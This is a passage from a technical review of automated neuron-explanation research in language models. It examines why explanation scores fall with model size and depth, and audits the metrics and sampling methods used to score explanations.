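Scores also fell with depth. Lee and colleagues found that most of the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons were in the early layers. This might simply reflect what GPT-4 is good at describing, but a different method produced a similar pattern. The survey *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2023 study that represented each neuron as a graph of the token sequences that activate it. In early layers the graphs predicted most of a neuron's activations with few false positives, but they gradually did worse in later layers. That study used transformers with an unusual activation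 function called SoLU, so it doesn't show that the same is true of all language models.

### Larger subject models had lower scores

Bills and colleagues then enlarged one of the three models at a time. Scores improved with larger explainers and simulators but dropped with larger subject models, so sharply that Atkinson and Feucht say they "plummet".

This is worse than the result for vision models, where people did about equally well on nine networks. It also counts against the hope that larger networks give more features their own neurons, unless the features became much harder to describe. The result fits Neel Nanda's remark that one-layer language models are easier to interpret than large ones.

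The comparison is more direct than most of those for vision models, which used networks that differed in age, design and training objective. Here the explainer and simulator stayed the same while the subject model grew. The comparison still does not show whether neurons in larger models are harder for anyone to read, or whether people could read them but GPT-4 could not describe them.

### Are later layers the reason?

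OpenAI suggested that the method works poorly for larger models "possibly because later layers are harder to explain". Larger models usually have more layers, so a greater share of their neurons may be in these later layers. Suppose explanation scores average 0.3 in the first 12 layers of any model and 0.1 in all later layers. A 12-layer model would then average 0.30 and a 48-layer model 0.15, although no individual layer had become harder to explain.

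This works only if the difficulty of explaining a neuron depends on the number of layers below it. If it depends on relative depth instead, so that the last quarter of every model is hard to explain, adding layers won't change the average difficulty. OpenAI's suggestion would then hold only if the late layers of large models were harder to explain than those of small ones, and that difference would itself need explaining.

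Explanation scores do not fall with depth in every model. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) explained every MLP neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for the research organisation Transluce. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* reports that average scores fell from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rose again. In some later layers, the neurons formed two groups, one with high scores and one with low. Dictionary features, the directions that a sparse autoencoder learns, may also be hardest to explain in the middle of a network. *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports a pronounced dip in scores at an intermediate layer in both the 9-billion-parameter and 27-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2.

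Llama-3.1-8B has more than five times as many parameters as GPT-2 XL and about one and a half times as many MLP neurons, but only 32 layers compared with GPT-2 XL's 48. A trend caused by depth could therefore look different in newer models, which are often larger without being deeper.

### Neurons with more meanings

Larger models may have more polysemantic neurons, whose behaviour no short explanation can cover. A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a neuron is either on or off and has K unrelated meanings, all equally common and all rare. An explanation predicts one of them perfectly and misses the others. If the neuron is on for a small fraction p of tokens, the simulated activation is on for p/K of them. The covariance between the two is about p/K, and their variances are about p and p/K, so

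score ≈ (p/K) / √(p × p/K) = 1/√K.

An explanation that perfectly captures only one of a neuron's meanings would score 0.71 if the neuron has two meanings and 0.45 if it has five. Scores can therefore fall considerably as neurons have more meanings, even if each meaning is perfectly clear. But an average of 0.151 would require about 44 meanings per neuron, so missed meanings probably don't explain most of the low scores in GPT-2 XL. The explanations must often have failed to capture even one meaning well, or the simulator must have used them badly.

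Jan Leike, one of the study's authors, thought mixed neurons were a fundamental problem. In the AXRP podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike said that networks use single neurons to represent many concepts and spread every concept across several neurons, and concluded that "the neurons aren't really what matters here."

In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how many meanings a neuron has. They used a language model to list everything that the neuron's top excerpts might have in common, split the list into single conditions, and grouped similar conditions. The number of groups is their estimate. They then had a model repeatedly rewrite an explanation from each group, using the explanation's score as feedback, which raised the average scores by about 0.05 to 0.10. The table gives the final results for four layers of each model, from early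 to late.

| Model | Layers | Average meanings per neuron | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 5, 9, 18, 25 | 2.48, 2.49, 2.22, 2.32 | 0.663, 0.620, 0.619, 0.550 |
| Qwen3-4B | 5, 9, 18, 25 | 2.29, 2.37, 2.26, 2.42 | 0.589, 0.567, 0.562, 0.574 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5, 10, 20, 31 | 5.05, 5.53, 4.70, 4.48 | 0.508, 0.390, 0.516, 0.411 |

The largest model has about twice as many meanings per neuron as the others and the lowest scores, as we would expect if larger models had more polysemantic neurons. However, there are only three models, and they differ in developer, design and training data. Qwen3-4B is about twice the size of Gemma-2-2B but has roughly the same number of meanings per neuron.

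The results within each model support this explanation less well. Liu and colleagues describe neurons in deeper layers as increasingly polysemantic, but their counts of meanings do not rise steadily with depth in any of the three models. In Gemma-2-2B, the score falls by 0.11 between the first and last layers tested, and the number of meanings also falls slightly. Unless the method misses many meanings in the later layers, something other than the number of meanings must make those layers harder to explain.

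Their scoring should also remove much of the penalty for neurons with several meanings. It is designed to compare each explanation with the texts that belong to that meaning, so a neuron with five clear meanings could in principle score as well as a neuron with one. Llama's low scores may therefore mean that the individual meanings of its neurons are harder to describe, or that the method did not separate them properly.

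### Meanings that are hard to put into words

OpenAI also suggested that a neuron might represent a single concept that people don't understand or have no word for. Olah expected very capable models to have concepts of this kind.

No experiment here directly tests whether a low-scoring neuron has a single meaning with no name or a mix of ordinary meanings, because the score would be low in either case. Comparing GPT-4 with people helps a little. In 2023, people wrote better explanations than GPT-4, so at least some of the neurons that GPT-4 explained badly had meanings that a person could put into words.

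Choi and colleagues found that neurons that were hard for a human expert to describe also tended to be hard for their automated explainer. This suggests that some of the difficulty comes from the neurons themselves. But the same simulator scored both sets of descriptions, so its weaknesses could have lowered both scores for the same neurons.

The forced-choice task would be a useful test here because it doesn't require anyone to name the feature. If people could tell which of two new texts activates a neuron more, but nobody could write a good explanation of the neuron, it would probably have a recognisable meaning that is hard to put into words. If people failed at both, such a meaning would seem less likely.

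### How much depends on the explainer

Low scores might also result from GPT-4's limitations. Average scores rose with more capable explainers, although Atkinson and Feucht describe the improvement as slow. Asking GPT-4 to generate possible counterexamples and revise its explanation based on the neuron's activations on them also raised scores. Larger simulators gave better predictions but still did worse than people, so a neuron can get a low score because GPT-4 misapplied a good explanation.

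Lee and colleagues tested whether presenting the activations more clearly would help. The original prompt broke up the text by putting a number after every token. In their simplest alternative, the explainer saw the plain text followed by a list of the tokens with the highest activations. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, this raised the average score on randomly chosen GPT-2 XL neurons from 0.096 to 0.125. GPT-4 scored 0.121 with the original prompt and 0.124 with the new one, so changing the prompt helped GPT-3.5 about as much as replacing it with GPT-4.

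These scores came from a weaker simulator, GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, and are not directly comparable with OpenAI's. Still, typical neurons scored about 0.13 or below across two explainers and five prompt formats. Better prompts and a moderately better explainer evidently don't make most GPT-2 XL neurons readable.

The scores may also not reflect improvements that people notice. Five of the researchers rated explanations from 1 to 5 without knowing which prompt had produced them, using only neurons that OpenAI's method had already explained fairly well. Explanations from the original prompt averaged 3.49 with GPT-3.5 and 4.37 with GPT-4. On neurons of this kind, however, the simulation score was slightly lower with GPT-4 (0.228) than with GPT-3.5 (0.242).

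An explainer may also work better on some subject models than on others. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that a model's ability to explain another model's features correlates with how similar the two are. If similarity had mattered in the same way in 2023, GPT-4 should have explained larger subject models better, since they were presumably more like GPT-4 than small ones were, but its explanations scored lower on larger models. However, the 2025 result comes from models fine-tuned to explain internal features, whereas GPT-4 only read lists of tokens and activations.

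GPT-4's weakness as an explainer could account for the low average score more easily than for the decline in larger models. GPT-4 was equally capable whichever model it was explaining, so it could cause a decline only if neurons in larger models were harder for it to explain. In that case the neurons really were harder to read, at least for a reader of GPT-4's ability. If a better explainer helps more on large subject models than on small ones, the decline could shrink or disappear as explainers improve. A higher average on GPT-2 XL cannot show whether this happens, because it involves only one subject model.

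### Transluce's explanations of a larger model

Choi and colleagues showed how much the tools can matter. They set out to describe all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Neurons in this model can activate strongly in both the negative and positive directions, so they described each direction separately.

Their main improvement was to generate many candidate descriptions and keep the best. To generate them, they showed GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, 10 to 20 top excerpts with the most active tokens highlighted. They varied the excerpts and the worked example in the prompt so that the candidates would differ. GPT-4 would have been too expensive for scoring the candidates, so they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as a simulator that predicts activations from a description. The simulator scored every candidate on new text, using the 20 most strongly activating excerpts and five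 random ones.

One neuron in layer 31 shows why the number of candidates matters. Five descriptions of the same neuron received these scores:

| Description (shortened) | Score |
|---|---|
| Terms related to technical information or official documents | 0.01 |
| Delimited terms, particularly technical ones | 0.04 |
| Mentions of stability, reliability or quality | 0.08 |
| Tokens with capital letters, especially "A" and "B" | 0.28 |
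| Word fragments such as "ab", "stab", "LAB" and "CAB" | 0.86 |

The neuron responds to a fairly simple pattern of letters, but its top excerpts include legal notices, software bug reports and Russian text. An explainer that looked for a shared topic would find none, and the neuron might seem polysemantic. If the explainer gets only one attempt per neuron, many clear neurons could receive low scores this way.

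Choi and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the best of 50 descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons, to make it produce good descriptions more often. For each neuron in the full set, they kept the best of 25 descriptions from the fine-tuned model.

They compared the automated descriptions with a human expert's on 100 random neurons. The expert, one of the researchers, saw the same excerpts, could check a description's score and revise it, and spent about 3.6 minutes on each neuron. The automated descriptions averaged 0.61 and the expert's 0.55. Their own simulator might have been biased towards the automated descriptions because it was trained on similar ones, so they repeated the comparison with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a larger model that they prompted without special training. The averages dropped to 0.38 for the automated descriptions and 0.34 for the expert's.

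In 2023, people explained neurons better than GPT-4 did. That had clearly changed within about a year and a half, when Transluce's explainer produced descriptions similar to a human expert's. The research group EleutherAI also reports that machine explanations are now similar to human ones. However, Transluce compared its explainer with only one expert, and the explainer had 25 attempts per neuron while the expert wrote about three descriptions.

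Both of Transluce's averages are far above the 0.151 for GPT-2 XL, even though its subject model is larger. Large models therefore don't have to score as low as they did in 2023, but this comparison doesn't show that the decline with size has reversed, because the subject model, text, explainer and simulator all changed together. Changing only the simulator moved the average for the same descriptions from 0.61 to 0.38, a difference larger than GPT-2 XL's average. Choi and colleagues warn that many differences between the two setups could contribute to the gap.

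To test the trend, researchers would need to use the same tools on smaller Llama models. If those models scored 0.7, better tools would have raised every score, but larger models would still score lower than smaller ones.

### Nobody has repeated the comparison

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have repeated the 2023 experiment with one explainer and one simulator on ordinary neurons across several sizes of the same kind of model. A few recent studies come close, and some of them suggest the opposite trend.

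In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on written records of chess games and varied the width of their MLP layers. Chess makes legibility easier to measure because the exact state of the board is known at every move. They scored each model by finding the neuron whose activation best predicted each property of the board, and averaging the results over all properties. Wider layers scored higher. With the model dimension fixed at 512, widening the MLP layer from 4 to 16 times that dimension raised the score to 0.53, above the 0.45 of a sparse autoencoder trained on the narrower model.

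This supports the idea that extra neurons help, but the measure doesn't describe a typical neuron. It takes the best match for each property, so it favours layers with many neurons, as Bau and colleagues' count of concepts did.

Yang and colleagues also tested English-language models in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel MLPs. One language model wrote an explanation for each of 1,000 randomly selected units, and a second used it to judge whether a whole passage would activate the unit. Explanations worked better for the medium-sized model than for the small one. Unlike the chess measure, this test used randomly chosen units. But the researchers had designed these models to have sparse, readable activations, and they compared only two sizes.

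*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) covers a much wider range, with training compute varying by a factor of about 1,000. All four of its interpretability measures improved with compute. These measures apply to a module that the researchers built into the models to represent concepts, so the result is not about the neurons that ordinary training produces.

*SAEExplainer* has the most suitable pair of subject models for comparing sizes, since both belong to the Gemma 2 family. Its explanation scores varied much more between layers in the 27-billion-parameter model than in the 9-billion-parameter one. The paper suggests that larger models may divide the world into features differently, but leaves a systematic study to future work. It tested dictionary features rather than single neurons, so even a clear difference between the models would not establish how size affects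 neurons.

The 2023 method requires the simulator's probability for every possible activation from 0 to 10, but OpenAI did not make GPT-4's probabilities available to outside researchers. Lee and colleagues therefore had to use a weaker model, and Choi and colleagues trained their own. This is much less of an obstacle now that researchers can fine-tune open models to simulate activations.

Cost is no longer a serious obstacle either. Choi and colleagues spent about 4.6 cents per neuron. At that rate, describing and scoring 2,000 random neurons in each of Gemma 2's three sizes would cost less than $300, not counting training the tools and collecting the activations.

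## What explanation scores measure

Repeating the 2023 comparison with current tools would show how explanation scores change as language models grow, but not whether a falling score means that neurons are getting harder to read. The score depends partly on the neuron, but also on the texts researchers test it with, how often it fires, and the formula that compares predicted activations with real ones. Several groups have audited explanations and scores since 2021 and found problems with most of the common methods.

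### Neurons that look clear in only one dataset

Researchers usually explain a neuron from the examples that activate it most strongly in whatever text they use, which can be very misleading. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) compared the sentences that most strongly activated neurons in BERT, an early Google language model, across four collections of text. A neuron's top sentences in one collection often had an obvious theme, but its top sentences in another could have a different and equally obvious theme. Neuron 221 seemed to respond to something different in every collection. On average, neurons showed about 2.5 patterns across the four collections.

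"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" gives two reasons why a neuron can seem to have a single meaning when it has several. First, an ordinary text dataset covers only a narrow slice of possible English sentences, so it may contain examples of just one of the neuron's meanings. Second, if a model places similar sentences close together in its activation space, the sentences furthest along almost any direction will tend to resemble one another. Random directions in BERT looked as meaningful as neurons did. But in the image classifier AlexNet, random rotation destroyed most of the concept detectors, so the illusion may be worse in some networks than in others.

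The choice of test text could distort a comparison of model sizes in either direction. Suppose a large model's neurons have more meanings than a small model's, but each extra meaning appears only in legal documents or computer code. A test on news articles would miss the extra meanings and give the two models the same readability score.

### Checking explanations on new sentences

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) audited GPT-4's explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL. They picked 300 explanations at random from the roughly 0.6% that scored at least 0.8. They treated each explanation as a claim that the neuron activates on everything that fits the description and on nothing else.

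The researchers tested each half of the claim separately. First, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and put each one in a sentence, and they checked whether the neuron activated. Then they searched a large body of text for words that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether those words fit the explanation. They checked the resulting sentences by hand and found more than 95% valid.

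Precision is the share of words fitting the explanation that activate the neuron, and it averaged 0.64. Recall is the share of activating words that fit the explanation, and it averaged 0.50. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and it averaged 0.56. Explanations paired with random neurons had an F1 of zero, so the explanations do contain information, but even the best ones are often wrong. For example, one neuron's explanation was "years, specifically four-digit years", but the neuron activated on 1959 and not on 2003, and it also activated in a sentence about revamping a website.

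The audit counted any activation above zero, however weak. This tends to lower recall, because a faint response to an unrelated word counts as something the explanation missed. It also tends to raise precision, yet more than a third of the words that fit the explanation did not activate the neuron at all.

Among the 300 explanations, all of which had original explanation scores between 0.8 and 1, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with that score. This shows that a score above 0.8 does not guarantee accuracy, but because the scores varied so little, they could still be useful over their full range.

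Huang and colleagues explain how a partly wrong explanation can get a perfect score. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000" and GPT-4 explains it as "the years 2000 and 2001". OpenAI's test used five excerpts that strongly activate the neuron, which all contain "2000", and five random ones. The mistake affects the score only if "2001" appears in a random excerpt. If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%, so the explanation will almost always get a perfect score.

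### Effects on the model's output

The second part of the audit swapped activations between runs to test whether the explanations also describe what the model uses the neurons for. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. The researchers recorded a neuron's activation while the model read "The year after 2000 is" and inserted it into the run on the 2023 prompt. If the neuron carries the year, the model should then answer 2001.

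They did this with groups of neurons whose explanations mention numbers, verbs, times or locations, which cover 27% of all explanations. Swapping the neurons with the highest explanation scores for a concept changed the model's answers about as often as swapping the same number of random neurons. Only explanations about numbers did better than random selection. Swapping the neurons whose measured activations tracked the concept most closely worked much better than either method. In the first layer, 20% of the neurons chosen this way (more than 1,000) accounted for 80% of the effect. The researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough.

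That last result is weak evidence about legibility, because a neuron may respond very clearly to years while hundreds of others carry the same information, and changing it alone would then make little difference. The failure to beat random groups is a more serious problem. Someone who wanted to edit a model's information about locations would have done no better using GPT-4's explanations than choosing neurons at random.

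OpenAI's ablation score also uses the model's output. It compares how much the predictions change when simulated activations replace the neuron's real ones with how much they change when the neuron is fixed at its average. If the simulation changes the predictions by 0.015 and the average changes them by 0.020, the score is 1 − 0.015/0.020 = 0.25. The score is negative if the simulation changes the predictions more than the average does.

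The ablation score penalises simulated activations that rise and fall in the right places but by the wrong amount, while correlation does not. OpenAI mostly used correlation because ablation takes more compute. One run of the subject model over a text gives the real activations of all its neurons, which is all that correlation needs from that model. Ablation needs separate runs for every neuron. With ten excerpts per neuron and two replacements per excerpt, scoring all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL would take more than six million runs.

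### Cheaper tests: detection, fuzzing and intruders

Scoring by correlation still requires a predicted activation for every token. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduced two tests that use only yes-or-no questions. In detection, a language model reads the explanation and decides which of several passages contain a token that activates the unit. In fuzzing, each passage has some tokens marked, and the model decides whether they are the ones the explanation describes. Smaller and cheaper models can answer these questions reliably, and researchers now use both tests widely, mostly for sparse autoencoder features.

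Papers usually report results as balanced accuracy or AUROC. Balanced accuracy is the average of the model's accuracy on activating examples and its accuracy on non-activating ones. AUROC is the probability that the model rates a random activating example higher than a random non-activating one. Guessing gives 0.5 on both.

To show what such tests should catch, EleutherAI describes a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word stop" is too broad, with high recall but low precision. The explanation "stop after don't" is too narrow, with high precision but low recall. EleutherAI argues that simulation favours recall, so it tends not to catch explanations that are too broad. Detection and fuzzing have the same weakness when the non-activating passages are random, since few of them will contain "stop".

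Both tests also need a written explanation, so a low score could result from a poor explainer. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested features without one. They showed people four passages that activate a dictionary feature and one that does not, and asked which was the intruder. In each trial, the activating passages all came from the same tenth of the feature's activation range, and that tenth varied between trials. The features came from SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters.

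People found the intruder 65% of the time, compared with 20% by chance, and 78% of the time when the passages came from the top of the range. Across features, Claude Sonnet 3.5's accuracy correlated with people's at about 0.84, although people usually did better. The test is similar to the forced-choice task for images.

In a variation, all five passages activated the feature, but one came from a different part of its activation range. If a feature had one meaning and were either on or off, the odd passage would be impossible to spot. Llama-3.1-70B found a passage from the bottom tenth among four from the top tenth 51% of the time. The strongest examples of these features evidently differ from the weakest, even though the dictionary is supposed to separate meanings. An explanation written from top examples will therefore describe only part of what activates the feature.

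### One neuron that fires on 1% of tokens

The scoring formula matters as much as the examples, especially for neurons that rarely fire. Suppose a neuron fires on Canadian place names, which make up 1,000 of the 100,000 tokens in some news articles. The explanation "place names" is too broad and fits 2,000 tokens, including all 1,000 Canadian ones. "Places in Ontario" is too narrow and fits only 500 of the Canadian ones. The table gives the scores of both explanations when the neuron and the prediction are each treated as either on or off.

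| Measure | "Place names" (too broad) | "Places in Ontario" (too narrow) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.99 | 0.995 |
| Recall | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Precision | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.995 | 0.75 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Correlation, all tokens | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Correlation, half the tokens from where the neuron fires | 0.99 | 0.58 |

"Place names" is wrong on half of the tokens it fits, but its balanced accuracy is 0.995 because its 1,000 false alarms are only about 1% of the 99,000 tokens on which the neuron is silent. Plain accuracy is even less useful, since an explanation that the neuron never fires would score 0.99. F1 and correlation over all tokens score both explanations clearly below 1.

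The last row imitates OpenAI's top-and-random sampling. Half the tokens are chosen from those on which the neuron fires, and half at random. This leaves most false alarms out of the sample, and the correlation for the broad explanation rises from 0.70 to 0.99.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested whether 18 measures give lower scores when concept labels are damaged. It used units with known or well-matched concepts in image and language models. The missing-labels test randomly removes half of the labels, which makes the concept too narrow. The extra-labels test adds random labels until there are twice as many, which makes the concept too broad. A measure passed if its score dropped by more than 0.001 for over 90% of neurons, both in real networks and in simulations.

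Five measures passed both tests: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU (the overlap measure from the 2017 study of concept detectors) and AUPRC, which summarises precision at every level of recall. With top-and-random sampling, adding the extra labels lowered correlation for only 60% of real neurons, compared with 99.9% under ordinary sampling. AUROC and balanced accuracy, the usual measures for fuzzing, also failed the extra-labels test. The failures mostly affected neurons that rarely fire. When a concept appeared in more than 10% of inputs, every measure except recall detected the extra labels.

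The threshold of 0.001 is very low. Random labels are also a crude model of a bad explanation, because real explanations go wrong in systematic ways, such as describing a dog neuron as "animals". But the results were nearly identical when Oikarinen and colleagues used real broader categories instead. They also tested whether each measure ranks correct explanations above incorrect ones for neurons with a known function, such as those in a classifier's last layer. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation scored 0.88 with ordinary sampling and 0.66 with top-and-random sampling.

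An explanation that covers only one meaning of a polysemantic neuron is too narrow, so a good measure will give it a lower score unless researchers score each meaning separately, as Liu and colleagues do.

Under Oikarinen and colleagues' classification, the forced-choice task for images is also close to AUROC. A participant who thinks a unit responds to animals, when it responds only to dogs, will usually still choose the right picture, because the other one rarely shows an animal. Participants in the vision studies could therefore have scored 80% even if they had too broad an idea of what many units respond to.

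### Sampling more than the strongest images

Testing an explanation over a neuron's whole range of activations is expensive when people supply the labels. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, by Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), estimates that labelling every ImageNet validation image for one explanation costs about $600. Earlier crowd studies saved money by showing people only the images that activate a neuron most and asking whether the explanation fits them, which measures only recall.

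The researchers mostly picked images that activate the neuron strongly and that SigLIP, a vision-language model, rated as likely to fit the explanation. To correct for this uneven sampling, they weighted each image's label by p/q, where p is the image's probability of being chosen under uniform sampling and q is its probability under theirs. An image that was 30 times as likely to be chosen as under uniform sampling therefore counted a thirtieth as much. Top-and-random sampling also favours strong examples but omits the correction, which is why it hides false alarms. The corrected method needed about a thirtieth as many labels as uniform sampling for the same accuracy.

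The study tested five automatic explanation methods on 100 neurons from a late layer of ResNet-50 and 100 from a vision transformer, using 90 images per neuron and two raters per image. The best method's explanations correlated with the neurons' activations at an average of 0.18 in ResNet-50 and 0.15 in the transformer. These figures rose to 0.21 and 0.24 when the researchers combined people's ratings with SigLIP's predictions. In the forced-choice task, people got 83% of trials right for ResNet-50. The same type of network can look quite readable at the extremes of its neurons' ranges even though a short description accounts for only about 4% of the variation overall.

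Some of that gap comes from the raters, who were wrong about 13% of the time. If 1% of images contain a concept, a 13% error rate produces about 15 false positives for every true positive. Limiting each explanation to a single concept also lowers the scores. In a separate automated evaluation, one method's score for ResNet-50 rose from 0.18 to 0.29 when it could describe each neuron as a weighted mix of concepts, averaging about four per neuron. This suggests that the neurons are partly polysemantic, but even the mixtures left most of the variation unexplained.

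### High scores for networks that have learned nothing

A network that has learned nothing should get lower explanation scores than a trained one. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia, a family of similarly designed language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced each model's weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance, trained sparse autoencoders on the original and randomised models, and ran the fuzzing test on 100 features per autoencoder.

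In the largest model, the AUROC curves for trained and random networks overlapped, probably because a random network still turns the same word into a similar pattern of activations wherever it appears, so a dictionary can include a feature for that word. One feature of the randomised model responded to the word "tasks" and another to "small", and a language model can explain such features easily. As a control, the researchers replaced the trained model's usual vector for each token with random noise, drawn anew at every occurrence, and scores fell close to chance.

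In later layers, the trained model's features responded to a wider range of words, such as terms for economic development, while those of random networks still responded to only one or a few words. The fuzzing score does not measure this difference. Features that responded to more varied words got lower scores in the random networks and, to a lesser extent, in trained ones. A model could therefore score lower because it learned more abstract features, even if a person would find each one clear.

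AUROC rose with model size in both trained and random networks, and the gap between them was wider in the smallest models than in the largest. Heap and colleagues suspect that dictionary size is responsible. Each dictionary had 64 entries per dimension of the model, so larger models had larger dictionaries and perhaps more specific features. Whatever the cause, scores can change with model size for reasons unrelated to what a model has learned.

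This effect is in the opposite direction and concerns dictionary features instead of neurons, so it does not account for the decline that OpenAI found. The results by layer cast more doubt on OpenAI's suggestion that later layers are harder to explain. In the Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, scores fell with depth in both trained and random networks. A decline with depth therefore need not mean that later layers have learned more difficult concepts.

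Some tests do separate trained networks from random ones. Bricken and colleagues found clearly lower scores for a random one-layer language model than for a trained one. Nobody seems to have measured how the scores of ordinary neurons in random networks change with network size.

### Scoring well without reading the explanation

A scorer might also do well by exploiting how researchers built the test. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, looked for such shortcuts in public test data. On Neuronpedia, a website that hosts explanations of model features, the fuzzing examples that activated a feature had 1.9 marked tokens on average, and those that did not had 3.6. All the non-activating examples in one test had the same number of marks. A rule using only this number and each example's mark count reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969 on 500 features of GPT-2 small, compared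 with 0.838 for language models that read the explanations.

At least one of the language models seems to have judged the explanations rather than used the shortcut. When Chen rebuilt the examples so that the marks no longer revealed the answer, the counting rule's accuracy fell to 0.499, but the accuracy of Llama-3.1-70B changed by only 0.001.

Chen used 400 neurons from GPT-2 XL, with the explanations, texts and simulated activations that OpenAI published. OpenAI's files list first the five excerpts that activate each neuron most strongly. The table compares GPT-4's predictions with other predictions, including some from Jev, a commercial model that chooses between listed options instead of writing text.

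| Prediction | Average correlation with real activations |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, from the explanation | 0.160 |
| Jev, from the explanation | 0.197 |
| Jev, from another neuron's explanation | 0.017 |
| 1 throughout the first five excerpts, 0 in the rest | 0.227 |
| Each excerpt's true average activation throughout that excerpt | 0.288 |

Knowing which five excerpts come from the top therefore produces a higher score than GPT-4 gets from reading the explanation. GPT-4 did not see the order of the files, so it could not have got its score this way. The comparison shows that an average of 0.16 is only weak evidence of an ability to predict individual tokens. The explanations still matter, because Jev's score fell almost to zero when it received the wrong ones.

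Chen splits the correlation r into a part from within excerpts and a part from between them:

r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂

Here η² is the share of the variation in real activations that lies between excerpts, and η̂² is the same share for simulated activations. The within-excerpt correlation r_w compares the real and simulated activations of each token after subtracting their excerpt averages, and the between-excerpt correlation r_b compares those averages. A prediction that is constant within each excerpt can score at most η.

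This ceiling depends on how the neuron fires. Suppose a neuron is either on or off and, out of ten excerpts of 64 tokens, fires only in the top five. Then η is 0.09 if it fires on one token in each of those five, and 0.38 if it fires on 16. A simulator that only recognises the right topic can therefore get a decent score on a neuron that stays on through a whole passage, but almost nothing on one that fires on single words. If larger models had more neurons of the second kind, average scores would fall even if people found those neurons just as clear.

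Chen concludes that readers can learn little about an explanation from the level of its score, but did not find that published rankings are wrong. In a test on 49 features of GPT-2 small, Jev's scores ranked the features similarly on the original excerpts and on new text without the position cue, with a rank correlation of 0.73. The decline with model size is also a ranking, so it is better supported than the figure of 0.151 for GPT-2 XL. But Chen compared features within one model, so the test did not cover many of the things that change with model size.

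### What a fair comparison across sizes would need

Researchers should test every model in the comparison on the same broad mix of text, using excerpts of the same length. A narrow collection can miss some of a neuron's meanings. In one of Chen's experiments, Jev's scores were 0.084 higher with 17-token excerpts than with 64-token ones, a difference of more than half of GPT-2 XL's average score. Researchers can still include extra examples from the top of each neuron's range if they weight them as in the crowd study. Without that weighting, the score will hide false alarms, especially for neurons that rarely fire.

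The models should come from one family and use the same activation function, since Bills and colleagues found that changing this function improved scores. The comparison should match layers both by number and by relative depth, to show whether the added layers cause the decline.

Firing rates are harder to match because they are a property of the neurons and may change with network size. Suppose an explanation correctly predicts every token on which a neuron fires, but also wrongly predicts firing on another 1% of all tokens. If the neuron fires on 1% of tokens, the correlation is about 0.70. If it fires on 0.1%, the same number of mistakes lowers the correlation to 0.30. The lower score is partly justified, since ten out of eleven predicted activations are now wrong. But a person might understand both neurons equally well, so it would be best to compare neurons that fire about equally often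 and to report how firing rates differ between the models.

Comparisons across model sizes should use the same explainer and simulator, as OpenAI's 2023 study did. Atkinson and Feucht report that OpenAI searched one layer of GPT-2 XL for directions that GPT-4 could explain well. These directions averaged 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The search maximised the score itself, so some of the gain may be an artefact, but GPT-4's limits can't be the only reason the neurons scored so low. An intruder test on the same neurons would help show whether a decline in scores comes from the neurons or from the difficulty of describing them.

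Each model needs a randomised copy scored by the same procedure. If scores fall with model size just as steeply in the random copies, the decline comes from the architecture or the test. If they fall only in the trained models, it comes from something the larger models learned.

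## How many clear neurons there are as models grow

Even a well-controlled average doesn't show how many readable neurons a model has. If 2% of a model's 2 million neurons are readable, it has 40,000 readable neurons, as many as a 40,000-neuron model would have if every one were readable. Researchers have counted clear neurons mainly by searching for ones that carry a feature chosen in advance or ones that turn up in more than one model. Both kinds of count mostly rise with model size.

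### Searching for known features

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) started with a list of features and looked for the neurons that carry them. They labelled text for more than 100 properties, such as whether a passage is in French, whether a word is a verb, and whether a named person is an athlete. For each property they trained a sparse probe, a simple classifier that predicts the property from the activations of a small number, k, of a model's MLP neurons. When k is 1, a probe does well only if a single neuron tracks the property. They scored each probe on new text by F1, which combines precision and recall.

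In a study of seven Pythia models, from 70 million parameters and 12,288 neurons to 6.9 billion parameters and 524,288 neurons, larger models on average represented a feature with fewer neurons, but the pattern differed between kinds of feature. Programming languages and facts about people became easier to read from a few neurons as models grew. The results for parts of speech and compound words barely changed. For some of the simplest properties of the text, the smallest models used the fewest neurons.

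Gurnee and colleagues suggest two reasons for these differences. Models may learn features roughly in order of usefulness, so even a small model represents parts of speech well, while facts about people get their own neurons only in larger models. Larger models may also split a broad feature into narrower ones. A small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a large model has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and people shouting online. A probe for capital letters would need several neurons in the large model, so the feature would look less readable even though each neuron had become more specific.

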